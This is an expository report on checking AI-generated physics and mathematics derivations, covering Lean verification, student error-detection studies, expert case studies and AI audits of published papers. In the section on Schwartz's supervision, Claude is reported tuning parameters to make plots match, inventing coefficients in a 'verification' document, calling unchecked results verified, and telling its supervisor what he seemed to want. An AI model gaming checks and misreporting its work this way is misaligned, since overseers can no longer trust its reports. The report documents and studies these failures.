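| Soft theorem | As one gluon's energy approaches zero, the value becomes a known factor times the value without that gluon | Errors in how the formula changes when a gluon is added |

The old answer, zero, would pass the cyclicity, reflection and sum tests. So would the new formula with its overall sign flipped, because every term would change together. The soft theorem can detect both errors because the amplitude for three gluons is already known. In the special region, the values for three and four gluons are

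A₃ = ½(s₁₂ + s₂₃)

A₄ = ¼(s₁₂ + s₂₃)(s₃₄ + s₄₁)

where each s is +1 or −1. When the fourth gluon's energy approaches zero, the theorem requires A₄ to equal ½(s₃₄ + s₄₁) times A₃, which it does. With a minus sign in the last bracket, it would fail.

The proof starts from the recursion, so an error in the recursion could affect both the formula and its proof. The soft theorem gives some protection because physicists knew it independently. None of these tests extends the result to ordinary particle collisions, because the special alignment requires complex-valued momenta or a spacetime with two time dimensions. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) confirms that the amplitudes for more than three gluons still vanish in general.

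### What a proof checker certifies

A model that translates a written argument into Lean may correct errors in the argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). They told the model to write this argument in Lean, but it returned a valid proof based on the correct factors.

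Lean rightly accepted the new proof, but that did not show whether the old one was correct. A numerical check of the written line at x = 0 would have exposed the error, since the expression equals 1 there and the faulty factors give −1.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. One estimate in the written proof bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five, so it is weaker. Lean has established the main theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. But readers cannot rely on Lean for the stronger estimate.

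In physics, a formal statement can also misdescribe the world even when its proof is valid. If someone defines the velocity of the thrown ball as v₀ + gt, with upward as positive, Lean will certify that its height is v₀t + ½gt². The proof is valid, but the formula describes a ball that accelerates upward. To guard against such mistakes, Tooby-Smith had people write and check every definition and statement in his formalization.

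## People as checkers of model derivations

Some checks, such as those on Tooby-Smith's definitions, need a person, and the claim by Lu and co-authors also covers human oversight. Several studies have measured how well people, mostly students, judge physics solutions written by models.

### Early studies with ChatGPT

Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Unreflected Acceptance*, gave 39 science and engineering students four problems adapted from the International Physics Olympiad. Twelve students could use a search engine, and 27 could use ChatGPT (GPT-3.5). The researchers had picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly. Students in the ChatGPT group wrongly accepted nearly half of the solutions they produced with it as correct. They averaged about 1 point out of 12, and 12 of the 27 scored zero.

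Students who knew more physics beforehand scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.37), but this doesn't show directly that they were better at spotting errors. The problems covered conservation of energy and inelastic collisions, but the researchers judged whole answers, so the figures don't show whether students overlooked broken conservation laws or other mistakes.

Dahlkemper, Lahme and Klein (2023), in *How do physics students evaluate artificial intelligence responses on comprehension questions?*, asked 102 physics students to rate answers to three questions about physical phenomena. Each question came with three faulty answers from ChatGPT and a correct one written by the researchers, all labeled as ChatGPT's. On the two easier questions, students rated the correct answer as clearly more accurate than the faulty ones, and the gap was wider among those who expected to do well on the question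 themselves.

The hardest question was why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a glass of water after someone stirs it. Most students didn't know, and one faulty answer scored almost as well as the correct one. Students also tended to rate an answer as more accurate if they thought it was well written. The answers were explanations in words, so this study provides little evidence about signs in a calculation.

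Three to ten physics faculty members also rated the answers to each question in a pilot. They judged the faulty answers more harshly than the students did, but they also made mistakes. One rejected the correct answer about the paper scraps, then admitted to rushing and probably misreading the question. But another objection led the researchers to add a missing condition to one of their own answers.

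### Subtle errors and false alarms

As models improved, their errors became harder to spot. *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025) describes two exams in a Georgia Tech course on electric power in which students had to find and correct the errors in a solution by ChatGPT.

In 2023, GPT-4's solution to one problem contained 11 errors, including a missing minus sign on a capacitor's reactance (its opposition to alternating current). Of 28 students, 21 found all or nearly all of the errors. In 2025, the newer o1 model made three errors on a related problem. Eleven of 30 students found all three, and seven found none. The 30 students together found 50 of a possible 90, or 56 percent. The students knew the solutions contained errors, so they might have missed more in ordinary use.

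The model's main error in 2025 was a poor strategy, though its arithmetic was mostly correct. The task was to offset a load's reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. The load varied between −36 and 60 units, and a fixed inductor and a switched capacitor could cancel it exactly at two values. The model chose the two ends of the range, which left up to 48 units uncancelled in the middle. Choosing −12 and 36 would have left at most 24 units uncancelled anywhere in the range.

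One student solved the problem without looking at ChatGPT's solution, got the same wrong answer, and didn't know how to proceed. A person working independently can therefore make the same mistake as a model, just as a second model can.

Talkington and Molzahn don't report how many students specifically found the sign errors. Such errors are easy to miss. Even their own corrected solution seems to swap "leading" and "lagging", the labels that give the sign of the reactive power, relative to both the usual convention and their solution to the 2023 problem.

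A later study also measured false alarms. Deutsch and Oca (2026), in *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, had 38 engineering students judge two wrong and two right solutions by GPT-5.1.

| GPT-5.1's solution | Students who accepted it | Students who rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanics, wrong | 2 | 36 |
| Electricity and magnetism, wrong | 4 | 34 |
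| Mechanics, right | 34 | 4 |
| Electricity and magnetism, right | 26 | 12 |

The students rejected 92 percent of the wrong solutions and 21 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, if only 5 percent of the solutions had been wrong, about four in five rejections would have been mistaken. Students who used AI more often tended to judge fewer solutions correctly (a rank correlation of −0.36), though the study doesn't show that using AI caused this.

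These solutions briefly justified answers to conceptual multiple-choice questions. A student who knew the right option could reject a solution without finding a faulty step.

Readers sometimes raise false alarms because they can't follow the work. Suárez and González (2026), in *Students' Validation Criteria for AI-Generated Physics Solutions*, asked 20 trainee physics teachers to calculate the electric field near a charged rod and then read a model's solution. All the solutions were correct, but nobody accepted one outright after the first reading. Sixteen leaned toward accepting it once they had checked a detail or two, and four withheld acceptance.

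Eight of the trainees had solved at least part of the problem themselves and could test the solution against the physics. One wrote, "I mainly looked at whether the signs were used correctly." The other twelve struggled to follow the integrals. Both groups were cautious, but only the first could have found a wrong sign. None of the solutions contained a sign error, so we don't know how many the trainees would have caught.

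People also have to judge a critic's objections. *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025) describes a system that gave feedback on solutions by participants in the German Physics Olympiad. The participants generally found it useful, but some complained that it handled valid alternative approaches poorly. The paper suggests that even these strong students may have accepted the feedback uncritically, but reports no measurement of this.

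Professional physicists know far more than these students and can design their own tests. As described earlier, McAleese and colleagues compared experts reviewing code with and without a critic, but for physics derivations, the most detailed evidence in this report comes from researchers' accounts of their own projects.

### Schwartz's supervision of Claude

In December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation he was confident he could do himself. He recounts in *Vibe physics* that he gave it only text instructions and did not edit its files. The resulting paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (Schwartz, 2026), credits Claude with all the calculations.

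The C-parameter describes the shape of the spray of particles from a collision between an electron and a positron. It is

C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

where the three λs measure how the particles' momentum is spread over three perpendicular directions, and add up to 1. Standard approximations break down near C = 3/4, and the project's aim was to repair the prediction there.

After three days, Claude had a professional-looking 20-page draft and had found excellent agreement between its formulas and a simulation. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the underlying errors. Agreement with a simulation doesn't test a formula if parameters were adjusted to produce that agreement.

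| Error | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The central formula came from a different physical system | Schwartz suspected it and spent hours confirming it |
| The draft asserted the effect of low-energy radiation without deriving it | Schwartz asked for a derivation from scratch |
| A "verification" document contained invented coefficients | Schwartz challenged the document |
| The equations and code contained various bugs | Standard cross-checks, which Schwartz had to request |
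| The code used an oversimplified formula | Hours of debugging |
| Some calculations lacked terms | Schwartz found them after Claude, GPT and Gemini had all missed them |

The cross-checks included comparing the result with simpler approximations in limiting cases and testing whether it depended on an arbitrary energy scale used in the calculation. Each check exposed bugs. Claude could do one in about five minutes, but Schwartz had to tell it which ones to do.

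The error about low-energy radiation shows how useful a well-chosen test can be. Momentum is conserved, so if a collision with zero total momentum produces three particles, their momenta lie in one plane. One of the λs is then zero, and C = 3λ₁λ₂, which is at most 3/4. The same limit applies to any number of particles in a plane, so C can exceed 3/4 only if a particle leaves the plane.

In Claude's draft, C rose in proportion to the energy of the extra particle. Under that formula, a particle emitted within the plane would push C from 3/4 to above its maximum. The correct increase depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane, so it is zero in this case. A physicist who thought of this test could have rejected the formula without repeating the derivation.

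Schwartz writes that Claude would report a result as "verified" without having checked it. At one stage, he asked it to look for further mistakes and it found none, although the central formula was still wrong. Claude also tended to stop after finding one error, so he kept asking until it found no more. But when he pressed too hard on one point, it eventually gave the answer he seemed to want, so repeated questioning can also create errors.

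GPT solved the hardest integral, and GPT and Claude caught errors in each other's work. Schwartz treated agreement among all three models as a good sign but still checked the calculations himself.

The errors he describes are mostly wrong formulas, missing terms and invented results. None is a lost minus sign or a broken conservation law, but he reports that Claude kept reverting to textbook conventions when the project used different ones, which is a common source of sign errors.

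In *Single-Instance Observables in the Sachdev-Ye-Kitaev Model* (2026), a physicist describes working closely with several newer models, which cross-checked the results and one another. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra then checked all the files shortly before publication. The account doesn't list the errors these checks found, so we can't compare the newer models' reliability with what Schwartz saw.

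### The dispute over Hsu's paper

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, used separate model calls to generate and verify each step of his research. In *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, Hsu writes that this arrangement, with human oversight, sharply reduces error rates, and that the paper's main idea came from GPT-5. The paper passed peer review at *Physics Letters B*, but other physicists soon disputed its central argument.

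The Hamiltonian determines how a quantum system changes. In ordinary quantum mechanics, it does not depend on the system's current state; theories in which it does are called nonlinear. Hsu (2025), in *Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics*, asks whether such theories can be consistent with relativity.

Suppose that two points are so far apart that light can't travel between them in time. Relativity then requires that advancing the system slightly at x and then at y gives the same result as doing so in the opposite order. GPT-5 proposed working out what this requires of a nonlinear theory. The resulting condition is

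[G(x), G(y)] + iħ(δ_y N(x) − δ_x N(y)) = 0

G is the full Hamiltonian at a point, and N is its state-dependent part. The square brackets mean G(x)G(y) − G(y)G(x), and δ_y N(x) is the change in N at x caused by a small step at y.

Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this condition tests whether a theory is local, meaning that the Hamiltonian at each point depends only on what is at that point. It doesn't test whether the theory is nonlinear:

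| | Local Hamiltonian | Nonlocal Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear theory | Passes, if operators at distant points still commute | Fails |

The problem concerns the local nonlinear theory that Steven Weinberg proposed in 1989. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski showed soon afterwards that it would allow signals faster than light. Suppose Alice and Bob share two particles whose spins are always opposite, and Bob's Hamiltonian contains a term proportional to the average spin of his particle. That average is zero at first, so the term vanishes. If Alice measures her particle and finds it pointing up, the average spin of Bob's particle becomes −1 and the term appears at once, however far away he is.

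Hsu's paper argues that nonlinear evolution stops operators at distant points from commuting (giving the same result in either order), so Weinberg's theory eventually fails the condition too. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, rejects that argument and gives a proof that the local theory continues to satisfy the condition. He agrees that the theory allows faster-than-light signals, but attributes them to the effect of measurements on entangled particles.

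The critics agree that Hsu's argument against the local theory fails, but they disagree about Weinberg's theory. Oppenheim says that it violates relativity's symmetry, while Diósi says that its equation respects the symmetry even though the theory allows faster-than-light signals.

The physicist Kajuri, in *AI's First Physics Paper*, calls Hsu's argument about distant operators inconclusive but thinks the condition could still be useful. It rules out David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran's newer nonlinear theory, whose nonlocality is less obvious. Hsu made a similar point in reply to Oppenheim and added that the question deserved a closer look using quantum field theory.

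Kajuri also cited a 1994 result suggesting that the formalism behind the paper is not well defined in realistic numbers of dimensions. Hsu answered that the result concerns evolution over large distances, not the small steps in his condition. Kajuri then asked one of the researchers who obtained the result, who said that even the small steps are ill-defined, but the exchange did not settle the matter.

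Hsu's paper also appears to contain a sign error, though the main dispute is not about signs. Just before the condition above, Hsu multiplies its left-hand side by −1/ħ², whereas applying his starting equation twice gives +1/ħ². Diósi's comment also seems to have a flipped sign, in a formula that Hsu gives correctly. Both errors are harmless because the affected signs multiply quantities that are zero, and neither Oppenheim nor Diósi mentions Hsu's. Readers who are checking whether an argument works may have little reason to notice a sign that doesn't affect it.

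The main flaw was hard for people and models to see. In his first blog post about the paper, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (superposer, 2025), Oppenheim called the paper unnecessary but wrote that he had no reason to doubt the mathematics. He added the objection about locality after looking more closely. He also reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro missed the flaw when he asked them to review the paper, and recognized it only after explicit prompting. If a model agrees with an objection that someone else supplied, that is weak evidence that the model could have found the error itself, or even that the objection is right.

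Hsu himself had warned that experts can miss a model's mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*. An outline of his Manifold podcast episode, *Theoretical Physics With Generative AI*, mentions "wild goose chases" and a rule of thumb based on whether the generator and verifier converge. But a verifier can confirm that each equation follows from the one before without detecting that the final condition answers a different question.

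### Sutter's talk and the errors nobody reports

In February 2026, the astrophysicist Paul Sutter presented a faster version of his algorithm for finding cosmic voids, the nearly empty regions between galaxies. He had written the new code with a lot of help from AI. Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*, reports that ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator said something seemed off. The algorithm mishandled the edges of galaxy surveys, and everything that depended on this step was wrong too.

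The flaw was in code rather than a derivation, and Sutter says it wasn't a typo or a factor of two. His account shows that a knowledgeable listener can catch a subtle error that the person using the AI missed. We can't tell from it how many similar talks go ahead without anyone noticing a problem.

Schwartz's and Hsu's cases can't show recall, the share of all errors that people catch, because they leave out the errors that everyone missed. They are also an unusual sample, because people tend to write about striking successes and embarrassing failures.

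Two reviewers who work separately could estimate how many errors they missed. Suppose one finds 20 errors, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer has found half of the first one's errors. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors in the derivation, there are about 30, and the two have found 25 of them. The estimate will be too low if both tend to notice the same obvious mistakes. Schwartz had several models check the same calculations, but he doesn't report how many errors more than one model found, so we can't make this estimate for his project.

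### The cost of expert time

In Schwartz's project, Claude worked through the initial stages in about two and a half hours, but checking and correcting the results took about a week. The whole project took two weeks and more than 110 drafts. Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months without AI, so supervising Claude was still well worth his time.

Schwartz needed hours to confirm that the central formula was wrong, even though he had chosen a problem he understood, knew which tests to request, and could recognize a suspicious term. Claude then fixed the formula after a two-sentence instruction. The gap between the effort of finding an error and the effort of fixing it may be wider for someone with less expertise.

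Models can now produce calculations faster than people can read them. In *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, Kagan-Kans (2026) reports that a physicist spent a year and 500 pages on calculations for his doctorate, and that Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced the core of that work in ten hours. At five minutes a page, reading 500 pages takes almost 42 hours, long enough for a model to produce four more calculations of that kind.

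GPT-6 Astra's correct answers to the day-long TheoPhysEval problems cost less than $3 each on average, so expert time is becoming the expensive part of checking. The specialists' solutions also contained errors, which Astra's replies identified after the organizers asked the model where it had gone wrong.

The time an expert needs to follow up a critic's flags depends on the critic's precision. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate and a quarter of the flags are right, the expert spends 40 minutes for every real error. Raising the precision to 40 percent cuts this to 25 minutes. It therefore makes sense to have software check the algebra first and leave the expert to check assumptions, conventions and the choice of tests. The expert should also check the central formula early, since a mistake there can make work on the later steps useless.

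The way a model writes up its results matters too. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes reading one of OpenAI's proofs about quantum information. The proof begins with a long routine setup, and what he considers the crucial step appears deep in the paper without any emphasis. The accompanying Lean proof did not help him understand the argument. Yuen wishes OpenAI had used a couple more prompts to improve the write-up, which would have taken far less effort than having every expert reader search for the main idea.

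## Error reports on published and released papers

Models can also check finished papers, including papers written by people. The errors were not planted as a test, so no answer key lists them. Someone has to judge whether each reported error is real, and unreported errors remain unknown.

### One wrong sign and three manuscripts

The 722 OpenAI manuscripts mentioned earlier cover 372 problems and came from an unreleased model. OpenAI posted them on October 6, 2026, and withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. One of the three was about Weil classes on split abelian eightfolds, a test case for a famous problem in geometry, the Hodge conjecture.

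When OpenAI released the manuscripts, it warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). Of the 719 manuscripts that remained on October 7, 300 had been verified in Lean and 419 had not (Voss, 2026, *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error*). Lean would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument, so that argument had probably not been checked in Lean.

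The two dependent papers show how a careful reader can miss a sign error. Someone who checked only those papers and took the construction as given could have found every step correct. To catch the error, they had to go back to the first manuscript. LOCA's reviewers would likewise judge a step correct if it followed from an earlier mistake.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4 percent, but this is a poor measure of how often the model gets a sign wrong, because it counts one slip three times and leaves out any error that nobody found on the first day. According to Chen, OpenAI estimates that each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, but a mathematician checking for other errors would need about three years to read all the manuscripts at one per working day.

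### An audit of astrophysics papers

In November 2026, the entrepreneur Casey Handmer announced on X that an audit using Claude Opus 5.5 had found nearly 1,000 major errors in astrophysics papers. His website lists 872. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026), by a computer scientist who works with astronomers, replies that many of these are the AI's errors and that experts could spot them quickly.

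The audit of 50,000 papers mentioned in Handmer's post was a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism, retractions and leftover chatbot text, and it found very little. The 872 major errors come from a closer look at 659 papers, the 200 most cited and 459 added later. That is an average of 1.3 per paper, which is a lot for work that other astronomers have used heavily.

Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, looked at a few of the audit's claims about papers he knew. The first claim on the list concerns a 2015 paper on how a galaxy's mass relates to its heavy-element content. Astronomers estimate that content from a galaxy's light, using one of several calibrations that don't fully agree. According to the audit, the paper's simulations match observations across cosmic time only if one mixes calibrations.

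Torrey thinks the paper's claim of a match is perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and he doesn't count it as an error. He finds the audit's "correct" version nearly unreadable and says it relies too heavily on a single calibration, which the field generally avoids. Durrett notes that Torrey co-wrote one of the papers critiquing the original claim, so he has no obvious reason to defend it. His wording suggests that the audit rated this error as moderate, although the announcement calls all the errors major.

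This first dispute is about how strongly to word a conclusion. No calculation can settle it, and a reader needs to know which calibrations astronomers trust to judge the dispute.

### Does the supernova method conserve momentum?

Torrey also looked at error 4, which the audit titles "Per-neighbour sub-grid boost breaks the claimed exact momentum conservation." The method comes from *How To Model Supernovae in Simulations of Star and Galaxy Formation* (Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues, 2017), which gives formulas detailed enough to test the objection directly.

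A simulation of a whole galaxy divides the galaxy's gas into elements. In one simulation of a galaxy like the Milky Way, each element has the mass of about 7,000 suns. When a star explodes, the program divides the explosion's mass, energy and momentum among the nearby elements. Seen from the star, the explosion pushes equally in every direction, so the pushes must add up to zero.

The program gives neighbor b the push

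Δp_b = w_b p_ej

Here p_ej is the outward momentum of the ejected material, summed without regard to direction. The vector w_b points roughly away from the star, and its length is the share of the explosion that the neighbor receives. Because the neighbors lie at irregular positions, a simple choice of these vectors leaves a net push to one side. Hopkins and colleagues adjust the vectors so they sum to exactly zero.

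Then comes the boost. A real blast wave gains momentum as the hot gas inside it pushes outward, until the wave cools. The simulation is usually too coarse to follow this stage, so the program multiplies each push by the smaller of two numbers:

√(1 + m_b/Δm_b) and p_t/p_ej

The first applies before the blast wave has cooled and depends on the neighbor's mass, m_b, and the ejected mass it receives, Δm_b. The second applies after the wave has cooled, and p_t is the wave's final momentum. In dense gas, p_t is lower because the wave cools sooner. If the gas is 100 times denser, p_t falls by a factor of 100^(1/7), or about 1.9.

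The program calculates the boost separately for each neighbor. Pushes that cancel will generally stop cancelling if each is multiplied by a different number. Suppose a star has just two neighbors, on opposite sides, and both are at rest. Each has the mass of 7,000 suns, but one has a density of 1 atom per cubic centimeter and the other has 100. For a typical explosion, the formulas give the following pushes, in solar masses times kilometers per second:

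| | Thin gas, on the left | Dense gas, on the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push before the boost | −16,200 | +16,200 | 0 |
| Boost | × 14.8 | × 7.7 | |
| Push after the boost | −240,000 | +124,000 | −116,000 |

The two elements together now drift left at about 8 km/s. A real explosion can't cause this drift, because it doesn't change the total momentum of the star and the gas. The example is extreme, since the simulations typically share an explosion among about 64 neighbors, which would rarely split into such different halves. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim of exact conservation.

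Hopkins and colleagues write that their algorithm "ensures manifest conservation of mass, energy, and momentum." They tested it by setting off explosions at random places in a slab of gas, and the total momentum stayed constant to within rounding error. However, the test covered the sharing of the momentum but not the boost. *Re4*'s advice to check a fluid simulation after the complete update applies here too.

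By these formulas, the audit's objection is arithmetically correct. The same paper has some evidence on whether this is a major error. In one comparison, Hopkins and colleagues switched off the adjustment that makes the pushes cancel. At high resolution, the resulting errors could kick gas at up to about 100 km/s. Some star-forming clouds propelled themselves out of the galaxy, and its thin disk fell apart. With the adjustment on, the disk survived and became thinner at higher resolution.

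Those successful runs included the boost, and whatever imbalance it introduced was too small to wreck the disk, so the main results of the comparison probably stand. There is also a physical reason to calculate the boost separately for each neighbor. Hopkins and colleagues cite detailed simulations of explosions in uneven gas, which found that treating each direction separately captures most of the effect of the unevenness. I think the boost is a reasonable approximation, but the paper describes it too strongly. Rerunning the slab test with the boost switched on would show how large the imbalance usually is.

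One of these two findings is a matter of judgment that a specialist rejects, and the other is a real inconsistency whose importance is doubtful. We can't infer from them how many of the 872 findings are right, because Torrey looked at only a few papers and chose ones he knew. Specialists could estimate the audit's precision to within about 10 percentage points by checking 100 findings picked at random.

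### Reports that come with a counterexample

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes how a mathematics professor at the University of Guadalajara used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them. He checked these himself and found that all five mistakes were real.

In one case, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol about a 2023 paper he had co-written, because he had long wondered about a subtle calculation at the end. The model replied that the proof of Theorem 17 described certain sets incorrectly, but that the theorem still seemed to hold. His co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier. Some of the other flags were counterexamples that disproved a published theorem.

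Five correct flags out of five is a small sample. A tool whose flags were right only 55 percent of the time would still get all five right about once in 20 tries. The AI also did not flag most of the papers, which is more informative. A checker with a high false-alarm rate would have flagged many of them, and the rarer the real errors, the larger the share of its flags that would have been wrong.

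Castillo-Ramirez attributes much of the value to how quickly he could check a flag. He can verify in a few minutes a report that shows why a lemma fails for n = 2, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. Wrong signs in formulas suit this kind of report well because, as with a − (b − c) earlier, a single set of numbers can expose the error. A reader can confirm it without following the derivation or trusting the model that found it. The two gas elements serve the same purpose for the supernova method.

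Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a much larger search for counterexamples in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). He and his colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems from recent papers and look for explicit cases where they fail. They then sorted the papers by the severity of what it found:

| Finding | Papers from January 2025 to July 2026 | Papers from August and September 2026 |
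|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 234 (36%) | 83 (61%) |
| Edge: the statement fails as written, but the intention is clear | 183 (28%) | 30 (22%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (6%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Total | 656 | 137 |

A theorem that fails only for zero, because the author forgot to exclude it, would be an edge case. A wrong sign in a formula could be minor if flipping it fixes the statement, or major if later results depend on it, as in OpenAI's manuscripts. The study does not count sign errors separately.

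A search like this can't find a faulty proof of a true theorem, because no counterexample exists. It would not have flagged Theorem 17 in Castillo-Ramirez's paper. It would also miss two sign errors that cancel. The 36 percent of older papers without a counterexample may therefore contain many mistakes in their proofs.

The drop in major errors is unlikely to be luck, since a drop this large would happen about 2 percent of the time if the true rate had stayed the same. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which matches what colleagues tell him. If he is right, the drop is some of the best evidence that model review removes errors from real papers. But he also suggests that some of the newer papers are partly AI-generated, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in those papers.

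The drop may also overstate progress. If authors check their drafts with one model and researchers then check the papers with a similar one, both models may miss the same errors. GPT-6.1 Sol's results would then make the papers look more accurate than they are. Estimating the real improvement would need a different kind of check, such as careful reading by specialists or the formalization through which Tooby-Smith found an error.

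### Who confirmed the errors, and what the checks missed

Some audits have had several people judge the flags. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, checked 100 machine-learning papers against their published code, which the system could retrieve for 87 of them. A model looked for places where the code did not support the paper, and a second pass tried to refute each finding. This left 609 discrepancies, about half with a test that a reader could run.

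Eleven researchers then judged 120 of the findings. They called 2 incorrect and another 10 trivial, so the precision was 98 percent, or 90 percent if trivial findings count as false alarms. But most of the discrepancies were missing code or mismatches between the code and the paper's description, which are easier to confirm than an error in a derivation.

None of these checks can show what share of the errors the model found. Castillo-Ramirez says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. Sometimes a missed error is found by accident. The mathematician who posts as theHigherGeometer (2026) received a report, with a counterexample, of a false lemma in a paper he had co-written, and suspected that the sender had used AI. The report was right, but the main theorem of that section didn't need the lemma. While dealing with it, he noticed that the paper had earlier misdescribed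 a key definition used in all the later results. Both the sender and the journal's referee had missed this more serious error.

Misses are easy to count in a benchmark where the errors are known. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, built one for studies of public policy. The first reasoning models found about 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, found 99 percent. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured precision with an earlier model, so we can't combine that figure with the 99 percent. Neither figure measures how well the model would do on derivations, where a single character can be the whole error.

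| Check | Who judged the flags | What they found | Were misses counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astrophysics audit, in Durrett | Torrey, for a few papers he knew | He rejected the first claim | No |
| Published mathematics, by Castillo-Ramirez | Castillo-Ramirez | 5 of 5 were real | No |
| Counterexample search, in Proofs and Prompts | The post says they were verified, but not by whom | Major errors in 6% of older papers | No |
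| Machine-learning code, by Iversen and colleagues | Eleven researchers | 118 of 120 were not incorrect | No |
| Policy studies, by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | The benchmark lists the errors | 99% recall for the best model | Yes |

The rows are hard to rank because the checks used different standards for flagging a problem. Castillo-Ramirez's AI flagged five papers out of a few dozen, while GPT-6.1 Sol found something in 64 percent of the older papers it searched, mostly edge cases and minor errors. An author might call many of those edge cases false alarms, since every reader would know what the theorem meant. The same argument could be made about the astrophysics findings, and Torrey objects to the first one partly because it treats a generous wording as a mistake.

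### The work of answering a report

Answering error reports also takes expert time. Durrett supports using AI to correct the literature, but he complains that people have so far spent their time fixing the AI's errors. If a specialist needed half an hour for each of the 872 findings, checking them all would take about 11 working weeks. Few people could check them all, because the findings cover many subfields.

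The form of an error report makes a large difference to how much work it takes to check. The momentum objection takes a few lines of arithmetic to confirm once someone has reduced it to two gas elements, but the objection about calibrations would need a specialist's judgment however it was written. An auditor who wants authors to respond could begin with errors that a short calculation or a runnable test can demonstrate, and leave out complaints about wording.

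Authors can also check a paper themselves before anyone else sees it, as Gehrunger recommends. They know which sign conventions they used, so they can quickly dismiss a mistaken flag. Castillo-Ramirez would have journals run an AI check on each submission and referees examine any concrete objections. He also wants each published paper to have a public record of reported errors, showing whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. Without one, several readers can report the same error to the same author, and an error that the authors already know about, like the one in Theorem 17, can stay in print for years.
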